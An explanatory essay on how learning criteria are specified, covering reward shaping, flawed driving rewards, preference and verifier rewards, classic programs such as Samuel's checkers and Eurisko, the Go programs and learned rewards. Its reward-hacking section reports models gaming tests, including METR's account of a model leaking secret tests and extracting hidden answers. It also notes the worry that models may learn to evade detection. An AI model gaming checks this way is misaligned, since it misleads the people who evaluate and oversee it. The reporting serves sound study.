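The shaped bonuses add up to 4 on both routes. Each step adds γ times the potential of the new state, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting, so only the starting cell's potential remains. The choice of route then depends only on the original reward. Ng and colleagues proved that this works in any Markov decision process, and that any other kind of bonus can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

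Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, these bonuses produce the same updates as using the potential to set the agent's initial value estimates. The designer's hint is therefore a first guess that the agent can correct from experience, whereas the naive bonus changes what the agent is trying to maximize.

### Design by trial and error

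Designers often add bonuses without this protection. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They were confident that 13 of these included shaping in the reward, to encourage behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such behaviour often goes with good driving, but a car should change lanes if a pedestrian behaves unpredictably beside it. The team studied eight of the 13 closely, and none explicitly separated its shaping from its true reward.

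Knox and colleagues then checked whether the rewards ranked some simple outcomes sensibly. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation scored the crash higher. This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway along a 10-kilometre route scores 5 − 3 = 2, while a parked car scores 0.

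A reward function can rank these two outcomes correctly and still tolerate too many crashes. If the designer deducts 20 points, the crash scores −15, which is worse than staying parked. But a car that completes the route on 60 per cent of trips and crashes halfway on the rest averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, the same as staying parked, even though it crashes every 20 kilometres on average. To lower the break-even rate to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to deduct a million points.

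Knox and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the nine published rewards. None required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world standards do not apply to it. One argument for small penalties is that a bad driver facing a large one may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the driving improves.

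None of these designers wanted cars to crash. A car that optimized one of the seven rewards exactly as written would count against claim 4 in the same way as Wiener's bottle factory.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or terms. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward this way.

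Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people choose reward functions. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. They had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

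Even so, 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task. One such reward gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, although the ranking of states looks sensible. Drinking earns about 0.3 a step with no risk, while an agent that goes to the food may become thirsty on the way and get −1 a step far from the water. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Many of their rewards worked when the food and water were close together but failed when the two were at opposite corners.

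In the study, 97 per cent of the participants added hints to the reward, known as shaping, even though the agents could have learned from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Trial and error can also fit the reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions on the grid under several values of γ and several learning rates. The rankings of the rewards under different settings were only weakly correlated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward that worked well at γ = 0.8 could fail at 0.99. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted. This is a single toy problem, and an hour is a short time to design a reward, but in a larger problem designers would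 have more numbers to get wrong.

Some researchers avoid writing a reward for every task by giving the agent a goal state to reach. If the agent misses it, the training program treats the state it did reach as the goal, so the agent still learns from the attempt. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues note in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (2025) that this approach often still needs a reward or a distance measure to judge progress. They have the agent learn the distance from its own experience, so that two states are close if it tends to get from one to the other in a few steps. A person still decides what can be a goal and how often to set each one in training.

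### Rewards for language models

A formula for a good summary is difficult to write, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Rudner and Toner describe an early use of such comparisons, in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these choices, the robot could do a backflip.

For language models, developers commonly turn comparisons into a reward with the Bradley-Terry formula. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a score r, and the formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

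P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. The loss is the cross-entropy from the previous section, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Once developers have trained the reward model on many comparisons, it can score answers that nobody has compared. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

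This procedure hides some disagreement. If 60 per cent of people prefer long answers and 40 per cent prefer short ones, the best-fitting scores differ by only 0.41, but a language model that maximises the score will always give the long answer. Developers usually weaken this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. They also decide who makes the comparisons, what instructions those people get and which answers they see. Claim 2 holds only loosely here, because although a person wrote the loss for the reward model and many people supplied judgements, nobody wrote the resulting reward function.

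Developers can set rewards more directly in mathematics and programming, where a verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored solution or runs its code against a set of tests. The verifier gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on such checks to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, and other developers use them widely.

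In a common version of this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training makes the passing attempts more likely because their rewards are 0.75 above the average, and it makes the failing ones less likely because theirs are 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

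People have to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, or write a program that chooses them. They also have to write or approve the tests. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program can pass by always printing 1, 2, 3. Some researchers have let models set their own problems or judge their own answers.

For many requests, a program cannot check the answer, so developers write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and have a language model grade against it. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the user to seek urgent care, give 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 4 for recommending a dose without knowing what other medicines the user takes. An answer that advises urgent care but also recommends such a dose would score 1 out of 8. The weights are judgements about how harmful each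 mistake is, like the weight given to a missed diagnosis in the previous section. Even if a model drafts the rubric, a person decides whether to accept it and which model does the grading. The grader may also give points to an answer that only appears to meet a criterion.

Language models can also write reward functions for other agents. Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of a task for a robot. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code. Eureka trained a policy on each, measured how well each policy did the task, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could write better reward functions. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also had the model choose how much to vary physical conditions such as friction in the simulation, so that the policy would work on a real robot.

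Eureka automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed, but people still described the task and supplied the measure of success used to choose the best reward. If that measure had been wrong, Eureka would still have searched for rewards that scored well on it.

### Earning the reward without doing the task

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or flaws in the measure instead of producing the intended outcome. Knox and colleagues object that such terms unfairly blame the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed function. The objection is reasonable, but "reward hacking" is now standard.

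A flawed reward function can do more harm when the agent is better trained. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments in which agents' behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. A designer who tests a reward on a weak agent may therefore miss a loophole that only a stronger agent would find.

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely among language models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that required tools and offered opportunities to cheat. The rate of cheating was 0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 88.5 per cent of the tasks, so cheating was not necessary for a good result. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence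 about the newest ones.

The figure for R1-Zero suggests that training on rewards can encourage cheating. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without that training, had a rate of only 0.6 per cent on the same benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as suggestive evidence from one family and draws no general conclusion from differences between models. It recommends that anyone reporting such a rate state whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

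*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave every coding model the same tools and instructions, so that differences in behaviour would reflect training. But its tasks were chosen to be hard enough to trigger reward hacking, so a rate from its tests would not show how often a model cheats in everyday work.

How a scorer decides to treat cheating can also change an estimate of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted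 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement.

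The shortage of long tasks makes the estimates even less stable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

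METR was only measuring the model, but a developer who trains a model on similar tasks has to make the same decision about cheating. If the verifier rewards stolen answers, training makes the model more likely to steal them. The developer can deduct points only for cheating that is detected, so the reward may also favour cheating that goes unnoticed. METR has a related worry that future models with far fewer apparent undesirable tendencies may only have learned to evade detection.

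## Heuristics that programmers build into learning algorithms

A loss or a reward determines which results count as good, but the learner still has to find them. Programmers help it with heuristics, which are rules of thumb, features, settings and design choices that they expect to be useful. The bonuses that Ng and colleagues allowed were heuristics, because they guided the agent without changing which policy was best. In most finished programs, it is hard to tell the heuristics from the goals. Samuel's checkers program is easier to analyze, because he wrote down which parts he kept fixed and which the program could change.

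### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead, assumed the opponent would always make the reply worst for the program, and scored the resulting positions. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It adjusted their weights as it played and occasionally replaced the least useful feature with one of the unused ones.

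After each move, Samuel's checkers program compared the score it had given the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, it had undervalued the position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. Nobody told it which move was right. Samuel noticed that a program that only has to make its scores agree with each other could do so by counting the squares on the board, which always gives the same number, and learn nothing about checkers.

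Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored positions partly by a term it could not alter, the difference in pieces between the two sides. Samuel regarded this term as one of the instructions "defining its task". If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and training would have taken it further from what he wanted. Mistakes in the other terms did far less harm because training could correct them. In one series of tests, many of these terms started with the wrong sign, and the program corrected them after 13 or 14 games.

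Goals and heuristics are not perfectly separate. In checkers, having more pieces is only a sign that a player is winning, since the rules award the game to whoever leaves the opponent unable to move. Samuel also had to give his checkers program what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every move keeps the win available, so a program that considers only whether it can still win can keep moving forever without finishing the game. He reduced a score slightly for each move of delay, much as a discount factor does.

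Training also cannot add what a heuristic lacks. Samuel could not define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, so his program could not learn them, and he knew of no satisfactory way for it to invent its own features. He had tried abstract measures that ignored the usual ideas about checkers, but none worked. With the features Samuel chose, the program became a better-than-average player after 28 games against itself, although it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

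### Why every learner needs a bias

Samuel's features made some ways of playing easy to learn and others impossible. They were part of the program's inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates the need for such a bias with a puzzle that divided an office. If 1 and 4 give 5, 2 and 5 give 12, and 3 and 6 give 21, what do 8 and 11 give? Multiplying the first number by one more than the second gives 96, while adding both numbers to the previous answer gives 40. Both rules fit all three examples, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer either.

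A simple example has three possible inputs, A, B and C, and the right answer for each is yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from inputs to answers. A learner that sees that A is yes and B is no can rule out six of them. Of the remaining two, one gives yes for C and the other gives no. If all eight functions are equally likely, every learner is right about C half the time, however it uses the labels for A and B.

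Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind for search. They considered a finite set of points, each with a cost, and algorithms that choose which point to examine next on the basis of the costs they have already seen. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible cost function f, and d is the list of costs found after examining m different points. Any measure of success that depends only on those costs therefore has the same average for both algorithms. With the eight functions above, let yes mark a cheap point. An algorithm that examines two of the three points finds at least one cheap one for six of the eight functions, whichever points it picks, and even if it uses the first result to choose the second point. Averaged over all possible problems, an algorithm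 that always moves to the worst neighbouring point does as well as one that always moves to the best.

That average gives every problem equal weight, an assumption that critics reject. Ten yes/no inputs have 1,024 combinations and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. Programs less than 1,000 bits long can produce fewer than one in 16 million of these functions. The rest have almost no pattern, whereas the problems people give to computers usually have one. In the small case, suppose "always yes" and "always no" each have a probability of 0.3, and the other six functions share the remaining 0.4 equally. After seeing yes for A and B, a learner should expect yes for C with a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.067), or 82 per cent.

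Wolpert and Macready wrote that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and used this to explain why many algorithms work well in practice. Their no free lunch theorem shows that good results require some assumption about the problems. According to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, Wolpert says that without such an assumption, keeping the model that does worst on the validation data is as good as keeping the one that does best.

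The theorem does not specify where the assumption comes from. Nautilus points out that evolution, not an engineer, tuned human brains to notice particular kinds of pattern. So although a machine needs an inductive bias suited to its problems, a person does not necessarily have to write it. Another reason the theorem does not support Claim 2, that a human must write the criterion, is that it takes the criterion as given. Wolpert and Macready analyze how well algorithms search for low costs, regardless of who set them.

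### Learning with almost no guidance

Richard Friedberg, a medical student who spent a summer at IBM, tried to do without most of the help that Samuel gave his program. In *A Learning Machine* (1958), he proposed a procedure that writes computer programs by trying many of them. Each place in the program had competing instructions. A "teacher" reported only whether the program had solved the problem, and a "learner" came to favour the instructions that had most often been present when the program succeeded. The method used no features of the problem and no knowledge of programming.

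Friedberg's machine did solve some very simple problems, such as copying a bit from one place to another, but Minsky estimated that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. When a program failed, the machine tended to keep most of it, whereas a random choice would at least have given a different program. Its heuristic of scoring instructions by their past successes also suited the problem poorly, because an instruction's effect depends on the instructions around it.

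Later tests of scoring individual instructions were more favorable. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in the second part of *A Learning Machine*, ran versions without the scoring and concluded that it can help. They also made progress by dividing a problem into parts and tackling them in order of difficulty, though this meant adding back more human guidance. Friedberg was modest about the first results in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, saying he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

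### Heuristics that alter heuristics

Douglas Lenat at Stanford gave his program AM, completed in 1976, as many heuristics as he could. It started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and more than 240 heuristics for proposing and judging new concepts. One heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting function. Once AM had defined the divisors of a number, it looked for numbers with very few divisors and so arrived at the primes. AM rated each discovery for usefulness and "interestingness", rather than by whether it helped prove a theorem or win a game, and Lenat wrote the further heuristics that produced those ratings too.

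AM's results impressed people, but nobody could tell what had produced them. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a wider problem with large, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In the article's introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they complain that an author's written theory may not match the program that supposedly supports it. The complaint fits AM, whose published list presented more than 240 separate heuristics, while the code combined them into about 150 pieces, some very large. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich said AM succeeded in its behaviour but failed in method, because no follow-up studies established why it had worked and why it stopped.

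Lenat himself thought AM stopped because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so the rules that had worked for sets became less and less useful. He called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, and AM had no hindsight about its new subjects. His next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as another kind of concept it could invent, test and change.

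Lenat found it much harder than he expected to create new heuristics the way his program AM created mathematical concepts, and the difficulty showed him why AM had worked at all. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP and made new concepts by altering the code. For example, one function tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items, then their second items, and so on until both run out. If AM deletes the comparison of items, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed AM's high rate of useful results to this close relationship between LISP and mathematics. Heuristics were long pieces of LISP code, and when he altered them in the same way, the new rules were almost always useless or worse.

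Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded that the way a program represents its concepts is crucial to what it discovers. For this reason, Lenat had designed a language for Eurisko that described each heuristic in dozens of separate entries, such as its conditions and its actions, so that a small change usually produced another meaningful rule. Their conclusion largely supports Ritchie and Hanna. Much of the knowledge that made AM successful was in the notation, where readers of the list of heuristics would not have looked for it.

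Eurisko is best known for designing a fleet that won the 1981 national tournament of the war game Traveller. The journalist George Johnson reported that the program had discovered the fleet's design principles "with some help from its inventor". Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. The program's changes to itself had mixed results. Eurisko wrote one heuristic that soon reached almost the highest possible rating by finding valuable concepts and adding its own name to their list of creators. The program could also modify its own control code, but Lenat reported that every attempt to do so had led to bugs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) looked back on the hopes that AM had raised and observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

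### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AM had to rate its own ideas, but a game's rules determine who wins, so a programmer can remove heuristics one by one and see whether the program still wins. DeepMind did roughly this with four programs between 2016 and 2019.

| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Board symmetry | Rules inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
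| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | No | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No | No |

**AlphaGo**'s first neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players from about 30 million positions in their games. Its inputs were the stones on the board and features that the team had programmed, such as whether a move would capture stones in a "ladder", a forced chase across the board. It predicted 57.0 per cent of the moves correctly with these features and 55.7 per cent with only the board and recent moves. The network then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win. During a game, AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

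**AlphaGo Zero** used no human games, and its input was only the positions of the stones, now and over the last few moves, and whose turn it was. Its single network gives a probability p to each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In every position of a training game, the program searches ahead with the help of the network and ends up with better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z. Training then reduces the loss

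(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large parameters. This is squared error for the result and cross-entropy for the moves. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each, but the search prefers the first by 0.8 to 0.2. The cross-entropy is 0.69, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network gave the probabilities that the search found. The network therefore learns to guess at once what the search takes time to work out, and the next search starts from a better guess.

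After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

Besides removing the human games, the team adopted a newer type of network and merged the two old networks into one. In separate tests, each network change added about 600 points on the Elo scale. A player with a 600-point advantage can expect to take about 97 per cent of the points in a match. People chose both designs, and they also built into the program the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the meaning of a Go position.

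**AlphaZero** had to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, so it did not use this symmetry, which chess and shogi lack. It also had no opening book and no list of what makes a chess position good. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, though the team used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat AlphaGo Zero at Go in 61 per cent of their games.

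The search still had constants that people had set. Among other things, they govern how far the search trusts what it has already found. It tries next the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose that, out of 100 tries, a move with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6 has had 79, and a move with Q = 0.3 and P = 0.3 has had 19. If c is 1, the first move scores 0.575 and the second 0.45, so the search continues with the first. If c is 4, the scores are 0.8 and 0.9, and the search turns to the second. DeepMind had tuned the search for AlphaGo Zero and used the same settings for all of AlphaZero's games, apart from adjusting the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves.

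MuZero's search used a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model predicted what the search needed: the reward for a move, the eventual result, and the moves worth considering. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method set a record for the median score on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. But a simulator that contained the rules still ran the real games and supplied the legal moves for the current position and the final result. In the Atari games, the reward was the score that the games' designers had created for human players. MuZero scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before getting the first points.

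Self-play has another advantage that may have helped the three later programs. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready showed that their theorem does not apply to problems in which players train together to produce a champion. Some methods of choosing the champion are better than others, even on average over all possible games. One self-play method can therefore be better than another in general, without any knowledge of the particular game, though this does not make any one program good at everything.

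### The dispute over the Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, whose reward hypothesis appeared in the previous section, saw the Go programs as part of a pattern. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. According to Sutton, building in their own understanding of a problem helps researchers in the short term and satisfies them personally, but their progress later stalls, and a method based on search or learning overtakes them because computation has become much cheaper. His other examples are chess, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends building in only the methods by which a system can discover things, not what people have already discovered.

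The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that the best-known success of neural networks, labelling photographs, depended on convolution. In this design, the network applies the same small detector at every place in the picture. People chose it because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. They also collected and labelled the photographs. Sutton concedes that vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but treats these as minor.

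Later work suggests that programmers can build in even fewer heuristics if they use more training data. In 2020, researchers at Google tested a network that divided a picture into patches and had much less built-in knowledge of how pictures are arranged. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when both learned from about 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. The extra examples made up for the missing heuristic, as one would expect if such heuristics matter most when data are scarce. But someone had to assemble and label the 300 million images, so the result supports Sutton's argument about design more than his argument about human knowledge in general.

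Language models have made the question harder to settle because they depend on both enormous computation and enormous amounts of human writing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton doubted that they were an example of his lesson. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, whose builders would then learn the lesson again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied in October that pretraining on text might do for a language model roughly what evolution does for an animal, which is born with some knowledge. On this view, the text supplies an inductive bias that would take far too long to acquire by trial and error.

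DeepSeek's 2025 results partly support each side. R1-Zero learned to reason from automatic checks of its answers, without human examples of how to solve the problems, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70. However, it began from a model that had already learned from human text. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples when training the main model, R1. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started with random moves and did not need to produce readable reasoning.

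The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's history of search and learning but asks which kinds of problems it applies to. One likely limit is whether a problem has a quick and reliable test of success. DeepMind could play millions of games of Go because a computer can decide who has won, but nobody can run millions of trials of a new school curriculum. By 2026 Sutton's essay was being taught outside computer science, as in Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*. Developers were still writing the tests and simulated tasks on which their models trained, and the cheating that METR found in June 2026 suggests that training depends heavily on how well they do this.

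Much of the disagreement is about what to count as human knowledge. Sutton is right that knowledge of the solution, such as how experts play or what an edge in a photograph looks like, has repeatedly become unnecessary, but his critics are right that people still supplied the network, the data and the environment. Nautilus described engineers moving to higher-level work, from writing rules to choosing features to designing networks. Since then, researchers have gone further and had machines discover the rule by which a learner updates itself. Even experiments that start from random programs can depend on a mix of instructions that somebody tuned.

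### Heuristics and claim 2

The Go programs are strong evidence against one reason for believing claim 2, that people have to judge a machine's individual moves because only they know what good play looks like. AlphaGo's first stage used human moves as the right answers. In AlphaGo Zero, the program's own search produced those answers, and people's only contribution to the criterion was to define how a game ends and who has won. Samuel's program had already done some of this in 1959, but it needed his features and his fixed term for pieces.

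DeepMind's experiments do not show that a machine can do without a human criterion, because DeepMind never removed it. If the team had reversed the sign of z, the same network and search would have learned to lose at Go, just as Samuel's program would have learned give-away checkers. People wrote the rules that decide who wins these games long before there were computers. The experiments also do not show that the human criterion was necessary, since they never tried going without it. They examined how a machine can reach a goal with less advice, whereas a test of claim 2 would have to change where the goal comes from.

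## Learning the learning rule and the reward

DeepMind's programs learned to win at Go, but people had written the loss, the procedure for adjusting the network and the definition of winning. Other researchers have built systems that also learn the loss or the reward. In these systems, an inner loop trains a learner in the ordinary way, while an outer loop changes the learning rule or reward used in that training and keeps the changes that improve another score, called the outer objective.

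### Two loops

In the taxi example, the first training step changed w by one tenth of the slope, from 1 to 1.5, and the loss fell from 2.5 to 0.625. The engineer chose this fraction, called η, but a program could choose it instead. One step takes w from 1 to 1 + 5η, so the loss becomes 2.5 × (1 − 5η)². Raising η from 0.10 to 0.11 would move w a further 0.05 and lower the loss by about 0.12, so the outer loop should raise η. At η = 0.2, a single step brings the loss to zero. The slope of the final loss with respect to η is a meta-gradient, which measures how a small change to the learning rule would change the result of learning.

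In general, the two loops are:

Inner: θ(η) = the parameters a learner reaches when it trains with η

Outer: η* = the η with the highest average J(θ(η)) over many tasks

Here η can be a single setting, a reward function or a whole neural network, and J is the outer objective. The outer loop needs many tasks because a rule can work on one task and fail on the next. For example, if both taxi rides had been ten times as long, at the same price per kilometre, η = 0.2 would have changed w from 1 to 101 in one step.

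### The best reward for a limited agent

A reward found in this way need not resemble the score that selected it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, wanted a theory of reward that would also cover play and exploration, which animals seem to enjoy for their own sake. They thought evolution had probably made such behaviour pleasant because it helped animals reproduce. In their model, a fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, and the optimal reward function is

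r* = the r with the highest expected F(h),

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random.

Singh and colleagues' first experiment used the food-and-water problem that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger, and drinking helps only because a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and placed the food and water in different corners from one life to the next.

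The obvious reward depends only on hunger, as F does, with one value for being fed and another for being hungry. Many other rewards led to higher fitness. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 per step while it was thirsty, although F does not include thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so it prevents a loss of about 0.4, which is less than the agent gets for one step of being fed. Some of the other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents ate too seldom.

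An agent with unlimited time to learn would not need the thirst penalty, because it could learn the behaviour that maximises fitness from a reward for fitness alone. An agent with limited time has to discover that drinking now makes it possible to eat many steps later, and an immediate penalty for thirst speeds this up. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as the fitness function, and a better learner might do best with a different reward.

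In the second experiment, food was inside two boxes. It escaped one step after the agent opened a box, so the agent had to eat immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues searched over 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version made opening a box slightly less unpleasant for a hungry agent than doing anything else. Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were still empty, and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn about the boxes only when the food arrived.

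The team chose F, the environments and the range of rewards to search, but the search, not the team, made opening boxes rewarding. If F is the criterion, these agents spent half their lives pursuing something F does not measure, which counts against claim 3.

The search took a lot of computation, since a single life for each of the 3,240 rewards takes 243 million steps and the team averaged over several lives. A designer could reasonably ask whether to use that computation for planning better actions instead. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues tested this with agents that had a fixed amount of computation. The agents did better when they used some of it to improve their reward than when they used all of it to plan with the reward the designer cared about.

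### From the Learned Policy Gradient to DiscoRL

An outer loop can also change how an agent learns from its reward. Researchers normally decide that an agent should predict its future reward, and they write an equation for correcting the prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) left both decisions to an outer loop. In its system, the Learned Policy Gradient, each agent produced a list of numbers with no fixed meaning alongside its policy, and a second network learned how to use the numbers. The outer loop trained this second network only on toy problems, such as small grids, but agents that used the resulting rule could learn to play Atari games. By the end of training, the numbers had a function similar to predicting future reward.

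Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Its learning rule is a neural network called the meta-network, and the training works as follows:

1. Many agents play, each in its own environment. Each agent's network produces a policy and several predictions, some of which have no fixed meaning.
2. The meta-network receives the agent's policy and predictions over a stretch of play, together with the rewards and a signal for the end of an episode. It does not receive the picture on the screen.
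3. For each of the agent's outputs, the meta-network produces a target. The agent's loss is the distance between its outputs and these targets, so if it moves left with a probability of 0.5 and the target is 0.6, training makes it a little more likely to move left.
4. After a number of such updates, the program estimates how much reward the agents now collect. It traces this result back through the updates to find the meta-gradient, and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents do better.

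The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its targets are meaningless at first. Step 4 is the same calculation as for the taxi model's η, except that it adjusts all of a network's parameters at once.

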